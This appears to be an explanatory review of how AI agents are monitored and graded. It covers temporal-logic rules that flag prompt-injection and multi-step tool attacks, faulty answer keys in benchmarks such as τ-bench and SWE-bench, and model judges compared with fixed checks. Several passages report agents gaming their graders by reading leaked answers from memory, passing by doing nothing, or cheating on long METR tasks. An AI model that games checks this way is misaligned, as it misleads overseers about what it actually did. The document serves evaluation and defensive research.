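Kekatos and colleagues tested how well a few general rules detect attacks on agents. They used recordings from existing benchmarks, mainly AgentDojo and STAC, instead of running any agents. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless alone but the last one completes an attack.

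A script sorted the recorded calls into event types by looking for words such as "delete" or "confirm" in the names of the tools. Five rules then required an earlier approval for each type of risky action:

- destroying something, for example by deleting or canceling it
- removing a protection, for example by unlocking or disabling it
- committing money
- sending information outside
- operating a device or changing a setting

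Each rule has the same form, here for destructive actions:

□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a) )

The symbol ◆ has no time limit here, so an approval at any earlier point satisfies the rule. In STAC's chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes something. The script discards the first two calls and converts the other two into an approval and a destructive action. Every STAC chain is an attack, but MonPoly misses this one because the approval came before the deletion.

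The main results for AgentDojo come from runs of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. A benign run contains no attack, so any alarm on it is a false alarm.

| Recordings | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | No benign runs |
| AgentDojo, all four suites | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
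| AgentDojo, Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The overall false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 123 benign runs, and its 95% interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. Even the low end would be too high for automatic blocking. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 runs contained a successful attack, then at the measured rates the rules would flag about 7 of those runs and 290 of the others. Only about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for human review.

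The banking result is weaker than it looks. An alarm is only about 1.2 times as likely in a successful attack as in an honest run, because honest banking tasks also involve payments. The study also counts an attack as detected if a rule fires anywhere in the run, so some detections may be alarms about a payment that the user requested.

Across the 22 models with undefended runs in AgentDojo, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs, depending on the model.

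The team also tested the monitor's reliability by checking the STAC events with their own reference program, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu, a separately developed monitor that uses a different method. All four flagged the same 347 chains. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm. An early step toward it was Schneider and Traytel's (2019) proof for a simplified form of MonPoly's method, published in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. The agreement is good evidence that the programs evaluated the rule correctly. But all four received the same list of events, so they would also have agreed if the script had translated the original calls wrongly.

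### Recordings without approvals or times

Kekatos and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to the recordings. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an explicit approval, and only six of the 483 STAC chains do. If the log has no approvals, the condition "approved earlier" is always false, so the rule flags every destructive action. A list of risky words would give the same verdicts. The recordings also lack timestamps, so the researchers couldn't use them to test rules with time limits.

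In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The user never has a chance to approve a proposed action, so a better search wouldn't find the missing approvals. STAC has several user messages per chain, and searching their text for clear permission raised the number of chains with approval from 6 to 39, but the permission came before the harmful step in only three.

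For comparison, the team examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents that must ask for confirmation before they change a record. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the change. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so the permission exists only in the customer's messages. Approval rules could work on such recordings, but something would first have to interpret those messages and turn them into events.

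### Rules about a particular payee

AgentDojo does record who receives a payment or an email, so the researchers could write two rules that use earlier data. One flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data:

□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p) )

The other rule flags an email only if the recipient has not appeared in an earlier directory or calendar entry. In GPT-4o's runs, both rules reduced false alarms but missed a few more attacks.

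| Rule | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any email or other export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

These rates are lower than the banking and workspace figures above because each row covers only one of the five rules. The banking comparison also uses just 25 benign runs. The typical improvement is probably smaller than GPT-4o's 20 percentage points, because the payee rule lowered the false-alarm rate by a median of 8 points across the 22 models. The rule could not have raised the rate for any model, since it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

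Replacing two of the five rules with specific ones lowered the false-alarm rate of the whole set from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection fell only from 69.9% to 69.4%. These figures pool runs from many models across all four suites. The remaining general rules still flagged many honest runs. A rule that checks where a value came from is also unreliable if it relies on text that outsiders can write.

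To show what time limits would add, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own timestamped logs. Under a rule that an export needs consent from the past 24 hours, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. Under another rule, it flagged the third use of a device within six hours but not uses spaced further apart. These verdicts are correct, but invented logs can't show how often such violations occur or how many false alarms the rules would cause.

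### The twelve fields that a log should have

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, so that future benchmarks can test rules about history.

| Fields | What they allow a rule to check |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | When the event happened and in which session |
| actor, tool, action | Who acted, and how |
| object, recipient | What the action affected and who received it |
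| approval_id | Which approval applies to the action |
| source, trust_domain | Where a value came from and whether to rely on it |
| state_before, state_after | What the action changed |

The three attack benchmarks in the study include the tool and the action, and some of the objects and recipients. They don't include a clock time, approval number, session number, trust domain or the states before and after the action. The agent's software has all of this information when it makes the call, so the study argues that recording it would add little overhead. It adds that an approval field will stay empty unless the user gets a chance to approve.

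The list is a minimum, and it has no field for an amount. The refund shop needs amounts for rules 1 and 2, so it would have to record them separately or calculate them from the states before and after. It should also record the amount in each approval, so a rule can detect a changed amount like the one in Arslan's trial.

### Errors in turning calls into events

A monitor reads events such as "approval" and "payment", but an agent's log contains calls to tools named by many different programmers. Some program has to translate those calls into events, and it can make mistakes that the monitor can't detect.

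The keyword script in the AgentDojo study made several mistakes when labeling events, and MonPoly applied the formulas correctly to the wrong events. The script originally treated any tool name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. Because "slack" contains those letters, it counted 595 calls to tools such as "invite_user_to_slack" as approvals, and each one prevented every later alarm in its run. The script also counted "get_most_recent_transactions" as a payment because the name contains "transaction", although the tool only reads past records.

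Kekatos and colleagues found and corrected the errors in the mapping during validation, which raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. They disclose the change, but the published figures still come from a mapping they revised after seeing results. An audit should treat the mapping as part of the frozen rule and give it its own version number, because changing the mapping can affect the verdict as much as changing the formula.

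The corrected script still misclassified 7 of the 54 tool names that the team had classified by hand. Using the hand-made categories for those 54 tools raised the detection rate to 79.9% and the false-alarm rate to 43.9%. The published false-alarm rate is therefore lower partly because the script overlooks some risky tools.

A translator can also introduce errors when it assigns times. One tool call may establish several facts at once, such as that a record has moved and that a channel is open. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that these facts must all share one time point. If the translator writes them as successive steps, it distorts every time limit without producing an error message.

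### Rules that depend on the meaning of text

Some harmful actions leave no distinctive pattern of calls. Kekatos and colleagues also applied their five rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people had labeled safe or unsafe. The rules separated the two groups poorly, flagging 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm is in the content, such as misinformation or private details in a message.

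One way to apply exact rules to text is to have a language model label it first. *MENTOR* (2026) does this to check each tool call before it runs. Its rules cover the order of calls and the permitted values of their arguments. Because the user's task and some tool results are in ordinary language, a model labels them during the run, and a deterministic program uses the labels to accept or block the call. If the developer logs each label, an auditor can later reproduce the decision, but the decision is only as accurate as the label. Some rules depend on judgments about which two careful readers could disagree, and logging the label doesn't resolve that disagreement.

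Policies are also text that someone has to translate into formulas. On the available evidence, language models are not yet dependable at this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language is not temporal logic, and newer models may do better. But a formula can be valid and still express the wrong rule, so a person who knows the policy should check it.

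### Checking the order of steps

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, avoid sorting tools by keyword because they write rules about exact tool names, arguments and results. Their system checks whether an agent followed a set procedure. Its temporal symbols mostly look forward from a position in the log: G means "from here on, always", F means "now or at some later point", X means "at the next call", and U means "until". For example,

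G(search → F cite)

requires that a citation follow every search. A program can't declare this rule broken while the agent is still working, because the citation may come later. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave such rules until the run ends, and use only rules that a partial run can definitely break to block calls in progress.

The system combines its rules into a compliance score between 0 and 1:

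C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) ÷ (total weight of all rules)

To test it, they wrote twelve types of procedure with loops, branches and lists, which required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did integer arithmetic and had neutral names such as "tool_a", so that an agent couldn't guess the procedure from the names. A program generated the correct run for each task and derived the rules from it. Seven models each attempted 360 runs per setting. Without any blocking, they passed the checks at these rates:

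| What the rule checks | Weight | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the right branch | 2 | 65.2% | 100% |
| Arguments stated in the prompt | 1.5 | 74.1% | 100% |
| Order of the whole sequence | 4 | 11.1% | 68.6% |
| Order of particular pairs of calls | 3 | 14.4% | 80.5% |
| Number of calls | 3 | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| All arguments, including computed ones | 1 | 68.1% | 99.6% |

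Every model did worst on order, and the final answers did not show this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed the whole-sequence check only 15.3% of the time. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on that check, but only 43.3% of its answers were right.

The rates are low partly because the check is strict. An agent passes only if all the required calls appear in the required order, so an agent that misses one call out of 50 fails. An agent that swaps two independent calls also fails, even though the swap does no harm here because the tools have no lasting effects.

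The weighted score can also hide a serious breach. If a procedure had one rule of each type and an agent broke only the whole-sequence rule, the agent's score would be 1 − 4/14.5, or about 0.72. An auditor also needs the list of broken rules, which the system provides.

Elkoussy and Perez then used the rules to block calls during the run. When the system blocked a call with a warning but let the agent insist, average compliance rose for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.596 to 0.867, while the two models that had complied best without blocking got slightly worse. A stricter setting ended a run after repeated violations. Of the three settings, this was the one under which three models complied least, according to the results table (four according to the text). Ending a run early also prevents the agent from completing the remaining steps.

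In a separate experiment on questions about code, a rule required every file path, number and name in an answer to appear in some tool result. A refusal to answer passed because it contained nothing to check. An agent can likewise satisfy any rule of the form "every refund must have an approval" by paying no refunds. To catch an agent that does nothing, the shop needs another rule requiring the agent to resolve the customer's request.

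Elkoussy and Perez could generate their rules automatically because they had a correct run for every task. A company with only a written policy needs experts to write the rules, and the experiments don't measure how often those experts would make mistakes.

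## How well does grading by final state work in agent benchmarks?

Outsiders have reviewed the checks in several well-known agent benchmarks, and their findings give some idea of how often experts write a fixed check wrongly. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a method for grading each attempt. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which the customer-service software company Sierra launched in June 2024, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model and changes records in a shop's or an airline's database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. The expected database, or the list of actions that produces it, is the task's answer key.

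### One customer, one correct database

The comparison is fair only if each task has exactly one correct final database. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a delivered item for the cheapest version on sale, and the shop's policy requires the replacement to be a different option of the same product. If one of the other options is the cheapest, and the customer has named the card for any price difference, only one change to the database follows the policy and meets the customer's request. The agent can ask its questions in any order and look up any number of products, because neither changes the database.

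Real customers usually leave more open than this, so the task writers have to settle the details in advance in the instructions for the simulated customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes these instructions as carefully crafted to help ensure a single path to a solution. The assumption that only one outcome is acceptable fails if the writers overlook another. Claude Opus 4.5 found another acceptable outcome when it used the loophole in the airline's policy, and the grading program failed it because the final database didn't match the expected one.

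*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives three requirements for grading by final state. The answer key should include every state that a successful agent could reach. The comparison should cover records unrelated to the task as well as related ones. The required change should be complex enough that an agent can't produce it with a trivial edit. Because τ-bench compares the whole database, it catches an agent that makes the right exchange but also cancels somebody else's order. It is weaker on the other two requirements, since it normally accepts only one outcome and the correct outcome of some tasks is no change.

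### How τ²-bench computes the expected result

In June 2025, Sierra released τ²-bench, which added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for a phone's airplane mode. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses its grader to train voice agents and describes how it works. The grader loads a fresh copy of the starting database, replays the expected actions on it, and compares the result with the database the agent left. A match scores 1 and any difference scores 0. The replay works as it does for an agent's log, except that the actions come from the task writer.

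A fault in the tools affects both databases equally, so comparing them can't reveal it. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the documentation for a separate version of the benchmark, describes such a fault in the banking tasks that Sierra added later. A tool for reporting interest errors wrote to a table that the original code had never declared, so the reports silently disappeared. The developers of the separate version added the table and noted that scoring was unaffected because the same code builds both databases. That is true for an agent that files the report, but in the original code, an agent that didn't file it would leave the table in the same condition, so the comparison would miss the omission.

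The database comparison is one of five checks in τ²-bench, and each task uses only some of them.

| Check | A run passes if | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The agent's database equals the replayed one | Code |
| Communication | The agent's replies contain every required piece of information, such as a confirmation number | Code |
| Actions | The required tool calls appear in the run with the right arguments | Code |
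| Status | Stated conditions hold at the end, such as "the phone has service" | Code |
| Natural language | A description fits the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" | Interpretation |

Each check gives 0 or 1, and the program multiplies the results of the checks that a task uses:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

The score is the product of the check results, so an agent that fails one check scores 0 even if it passes the others. An agent that makes the right exchange but never tells the customer a required refund amount gets 1 × 0 = 0. Multiplication also compounds the checks' own errors. If three checks each wrongly and independently failed 5% of good runs, about 14% of good runs would fail.

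τ²-bench scores from different domains may not be comparable because the checks differ so much. Barres and colleagues grade telecom tasks only by using code to test status conditions. Inspect Evals' separate version of the benchmark bases airline scores partly on a model's judgment of whether the agent met goals written in plain language.

The two versions nevertheless gave GPT-5 similar scores. It got 82.5% on retail, 58.0% on airline and 93.9% on telecom in the separate version, compared with 81.6%, 62.5% and 95.8% on Sierra's leaderboard. All three differences are within one standard error. This suggests other developers can reproduce the benchmark's results, although they would also reproduce any mistakes in the answer keys.

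The simulated customer can also cause a wrong verdict. If the customer asks for the wrong item and the agent supplies it, the program counts the mismatch against the agent. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40% of the retail conversations they examined, and errors they classed as critical in 12%. In telecom, where the customer's tools restrict what it can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

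### Mistakes in the answer keys

The example of exchanging an item for its cheapest version is based on a real τ-bench task whose answer key was wrong. The expected action was to exchange the item for itself, which the policy forbids. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this error when they reviewed every airline and retail task by hand.

In one airline task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key included one for $150. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed (a false alarm), while one that broke it could pass (a miss).

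Other answer keys contained different kinds of mistakes:

- One charged a customer for two bags that the airline's allowance made free.
- One put the wrong passengers on two bookings.
- One accepted only one of two flight combinations that both counted as the second-cheapest.
- One accepted "no longer needed" as the reason for canceling an order but not "ordered by mistake", although the policy allowed both.

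Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors like these capped scores at about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. In one example, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the program accepts only one.

HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, gives a similar count. Its *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems in their grading or specification. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the page links to *SABER*, whose appendix also lists 24 airline corrections. HAL now offers a "clean" version with the other 26 tasks.

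Agents can still pass some tasks that have known problems. One agent on Princeton's leaderboard scores 58.8% on the original 50 tasks, but the highest possible score would be 52% if every task with a known problem were impossible to pass. Some of the flawed keys accept one good outcome and reject another, so an agent passes if it happens to choose the accepted one. Several of the corrections in *SABER* would not change the result of a database comparison, because the original and corrected keys lead to the same final database. For example, one correction removes an unnecessary calculation from the expected actions, and another allows the agent to cancel two separate orders in either sequence.

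Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys and clarified the instructions, then tested three models on both the original and revised benchmarks. The table shows each model's average score over three runs, without the safeguards that the paper proposes for agents.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
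| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks. A developer who chose an agent for an airline by the original scores could have picked the wrong model, which is a more serious problem than every model scoring too low by the same amount. With only 50 tasks, though, some of the change may be due to chance. The models also had clearer instructions in the second version, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from the corrected keys.

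The corrections can be disputed too. In another airline task, the customer claims that somebody approved a cancellation over the phone. In the original answer key, the agent only looks up the booking, while in the corrected key it cancels the booking. A stricter reader of the policy might want the agent to refuse, since the only evidence of the approval is the customer's claim. A program can apply an answer key without interpreting the policy, but whoever writes the key has to interpret it.

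τ²-bench still contained the faulty airline and retail tasks, according to Cuadron and colleagues. Sierra corrected tasks in the next version, τ³-bench, which Barres dates to March 18, 2026, about 21 months after the first release. In its announcement, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the company reports a broad set of fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. It credits an audit by Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues also work, and contributions from others, including Anthropic. The fixes replace incorrect expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading criteria. The announcement doesn't count them, but the documentation for another testing tool, EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, mentions more than 75 across the airline, retail and banking tasks.

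### Passing by doing nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which could read the policy and use the tools, passed about 35% of the airline tasks. The database comparison can't distinguish an agent that refused for a good reason from one that did no work.

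Correct answer keys don't solve this problem. Four of the airline corrections in *SABER* add a database change to a task that previously required none, so an agent that does nothing can no longer pass those tasks. But at least three corrections remove every required change from a task. For example, the corrected key for the delayed flight task has no certificate, so an agent that ignores the customer now ends with the correct database.

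The telecom tasks in τ²-bench avoid the problem because each one begins with something broken, such as a phone left in airplane mode. The program that generates the tasks confirms that the final conditions hold after all the expected repairs and not before, so an agent that does nothing fails.

A grading model could catch an empty agent in any airline task whose goals include explaining the refusal. Sierra doesn't report how an empty agent scores on the corrected τ³-bench tasks, so its announcement isn't evidence that the gap has closed.

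A company that checks its own agents could tell a refusal from inaction by having the agents record each refusal. Before turning down a request, the agent would call a tool that adds a database entry with the booking number and the policy clause it was relying on. A program could then check whether the clause applied to that type of ticket, but not whether the agent had explained it politely.

### Software tests as a fixed check

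Coding benchmarks use another kind of fixed check. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a bug report from a real software project and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code. A program then runs tests to check whether the patched code behaves as expected. This is more flexible than comparing files, since different patches can fix the same bug. But the tests can still pass a patch that doesn't fix the bug or fail one that does.

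Weak tests let faulty patches pass. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch, usually because the tests didn't cover some unusual case. They report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Small errors can change the rankings because the leading agents' scores are close.

Tests that are too strict reject good patches. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models had often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests. That is about 82 problems, or roughly 16% of the full set of 500. The true share is probably higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken, or around 220 tasks.

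Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, had similar faults. Its developers changed 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026. The instructions for one task called for a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL, so an agent that followed the instructions couldn't pass. After the changes, agents passed several tasks that none had solved before, so the earlier failures weren't good evidence that those tasks were beyond the agents' abilities.

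The fault rates of these benchmarks aren't directly comparable because the reviewers chose tasks and defined flaws differently. Still, people with time and expertise wrote these checks, and later reviewers found problems in a substantial share of them. A company that writes fixed rules for its own agents should expect similar problems in its first version.

### Passing by cheating

An agent can also pass a seemingly sound check in a way its designers didn't intend. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in KernelBench, a benchmark where agents write fast code for graphics processors. The grading program left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them instead of computing them. The researchers also found that an agent could score 100% on another coding benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without completing any tasks.

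An agent can also be given the answers before a run begins. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed all the results for one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The final databases may have been right, but the scores didn't measure how well the agent could handle an unfamiliar customer.

A measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, shows how much this can matter. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR published figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ because METR used a different rule for each to score the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest figure counts those runs as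 failures, and the highest counts them as successes.

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest for the same model. Neither is precise, especially since METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. But the size of the gap shows that much of the model's apparent success on long tasks came from runs in which it cheated.

Final-state checks can miss shortcuts because they ignore how the agent reached the state. An auditor with a full log can add rules against specific shortcuts, such as opening the answer file or changing the tests, but someone has to anticipate each one. The alternative is to have a person or a model read the runs that passed and look for shortcuts that no rule covers.

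### Correcting a key and regrading old runs

The record of these benchmarks is a strong reason not to trust a fixed check just because a program applies it. The main counterargument is that the rules are in a file anyone can inspect, so people can find a wrong rule, correct it and apply the new version to every stored run.

Take the $150 certificate for the delayed flight. To correct past results, the benchmark's developers would do the following:

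1. Remove the certificate from the expected actions and give the key a new version number.
2. Replay the corrected actions on a fresh database.
3. Compare the result with the final database from every stored run of that task.
4. Publish the old and new verdicts together.

Agents that correctly withheld the certificate would now pass this check, and those that issued it would fail. The developers wouldn't need to call a model, and the verdicts on other tasks would stay the same. With a model judge, they could rewrite the prompt and judge the runs again, but the new prompt might also change verdicts that had been right.

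Developers can correct a leaderboard by regrading stored runs only if they saved each run's final database or a complete list of the changes the agent made, not just the scores.

It also works only if the correction leaves the agent's task unchanged. If the developers rewrite a vague instruction so that the customer names a particular card, they can't tell from an old run what the agent would have done with the new information, so they have to run the agent again. Many of the changes in *SABER* were of this kind, and so was the Terminal-Bench change from mismatched to consistent instructions.

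The simplest correction is to drop the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores from the rest, which is possible whenever a leaderboard has kept the result for each task. Having fewer tasks makes the scores less precise. For an agent that passes 58% of tasks in a single attempt at each, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and nearly 10 with Princeton HAL's 26.

Corrections can bias scores upward because people investigate surprising failures more often than surprising passes, so mistakes that inflate scores are more likely to remain. A company has more reason to look for a mistake in the answer key when its model fails a task than when it passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also concentrated on problems that models had failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too weak.

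Developers can take several precautions from the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. They can write a program that solves each task correctly and confirm that it passes, and they can investigate odd patterns, such as an agent that fails the easy tasks but passes the hard ones. Running an empty agent is another simple test, and it would have exposed the problem with the airline refusals before τ-bench was released. Reviewers should also read a random sample of passed runs, since neither a correct solution nor an empty agent will reveal every shortcut. When they change a key, they should apply it to every model's stored runs and keep the old scores available so others can see which models gained from the correction.

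## Do model judges make more mistakes than recomputed checks?

In a few studies, researchers scored the same agent runs with both a fixed check and a model judge, and the results differ. On desktop tasks, the fixed check made far fewer mistakes. On web tasks, the two made about as many mistakes, but the fixed rules erred mostly by rejecting good runs and the judges mostly by passing bad ones. In a simulated refund desk, the best judge caught more faults than the rules did.

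Some of these fixed checks read the application's final state directly, and others apply rules to the recorded steps. None rebuilds a whole state from a protected log, so the studies measure mistakes in the rules and the judges but not the mistakes that a bad log would cause.

### Desktop tasks with human verdicts

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, an AI agent wrote a verifier, a program that reads the application's data after a run. Depending on the application, the verifier may query a database, parse a saved file or read a running browser's settings. Each task has about seven checks on average, and the agent being tested succeeds only if all of them pass.

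Human annotators reviewed 120 finished runs. The verifier and a model judge then scored the same runs against the same checklists.

| Agreement with the human annotators | Model judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 95 of 120 (79%) | 113 of 120 (94%) |
| Single checklist items | 92.2% | 97.3% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because one wrong item can reverse the verdict. If mistakes on separate items were independent, the judge would get all seven items right on only 57% of tasks and the verifier on 83%. Both did better than that, probably because mistakes cluster in the same tasks. A mistake on one item also doesn't change the verdict if the agent failed another item.

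Wei and colleagues attribute the judge's mistakes mainly to what it could see. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then looked at screenshots from those steps and could request more. In one spreadsheet task, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell instead of putting each word in its own cell. The two results look almost the same in a screenshot, but the verifier reads the cells and finds the second one empty. Terminal windows cause a similar problem because an error message may have scrolled out of view.

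The paper doesn't name the judge model, so readers can't tell whether a stronger one would have narrowed the gap. Two choices also favored the verifiers. The benchmark excludes 17 tasks with a requirement that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. The team had repaired the verifiers before the comparison, using a model's verdicts to find their bugs. Before the repairs, the verifiers agreed with the annotators on 85.2% of the same 120 tasks, or about 102 tasks, only seven more than the judge.

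One of these bugs involved a photo program called darktable. The verifier looked for the photos' tags in the wrong database file, so it failed four of ten requirements that the agent had met. A model that looked at the screenshots marked all ten as met. The team found verifier errors in 76 of 450 practice runs and repaired 68 of them, so the 94% figure describes the check after debugging.

### A refund desk with planted faults

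In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) plants the faults, so the test doesn't need human verdicts. An agent at a simulated customer-support desk must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility before it pays a refund. If the customer isn't eligible, the agent escalates the case to a person. A script that always follows this procedure produced 100 clean runs. Another program made a single change to copies of such runs and replayed the altered tool calls, which produced 300 faulty runs, each with a known error.

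Five checkers scored all 400 runs. The judges used two small models that run on an ordinary workstation, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters (14B) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (8B). The last column of the table gives a measure called paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

| Checker | What it read | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
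|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | All steps, but not the wording of the reply | 66.7% | 0% | +0.60 |
| 14B judge, reply only | The request and the final reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B judge, every step | All steps and the reply | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8B judge, every step | All steps and the reply | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Majority of three 14B verdicts | All steps and the reply | 84.3% | 1% | +0.81 |

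The share of faults flagged is a poor measure by itself. The 8B judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs because it flagged almost everything. The same problem is easier to overlook in the judge given only the reply. Four of the six types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so this judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean original. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the originals just as often. A developer who hadn't tested the originals would have wrongly concluded that the judge could detect these faults.

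The results for each type of fault show where the rules and the better judge differ.

| Planted fault | Eight rules | Judge, reply only | 14B judge, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Paid without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Paid the wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 100% |
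| Stopped too early | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% |

The rules catch either every fault of a type or none, depending on whether a rule covers that type. No rule requires the agent to use its tools in a particular order, and none checks the reply. The step-by-step judge did better overall because it could recognize a pointless lookup without a rule against it, but it was poor at checking the reply. The program added one of four invented sentences to the reply, and the judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times but the other three only once in 42 runs. It accepted a claim that the agent had canceled a subscription, although no step mentioned a subscription.

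The recomputed checks and the judge both had a 0% false-alarm rate, but neither result shows that the method would avoid false alarms on real runs. The clean runs came from a script designed to satisfy the rules, so the checks couldn't flag them. For the judge, 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

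### A rule that fitted the test too well

After seeing the results, Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the steps to follow the script's sequence. It caught all 50 faults in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy, and it flagged none of the clean runs. With this rule, the fixed check would have caught 250 of the 300 faults, close to the judge's 257.

The rule did much worse on a real agent. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 cases itself, and 47 of them passed both the eight rules and a check of the outcome. The ninth rule flagged 27 of those 47. The agent had escalated more than once in 25 cases, escalated without checking eligibility in 17, and looked up the customer twice in two, with some cases counted more than once. Many of these alarms were probably false, because the written procedure requires the eligibility check before the agent moves money, and escalating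 a case moves none.

The ninth rule looked perfect on the test because it was a copy of the script that had produced the clean runs. Someone who writes rules from a few model runs can make the same mistake, so the rules need testing on good runs that followed different steps.

The step-by-step judge also did worse on the real agent. The agent stopped too early in all 13 cases that the original checks flagged, and the judge caught only six of them. In the same round of tests, it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The planted stops ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the case, whereas the seven real ones that the judge missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the same model acted as both agent and judge.

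### Web tasks with more than one acceptable answer

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found a serious weakness in fixed rules. The team collected 1,302 runs by agents that used websites to shop, find information or update records. Experts decided whether each run had succeeded, and the team compared their decisions with those of the benchmarks' official rules and 12 model judges.

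The official rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule rejected this because it accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

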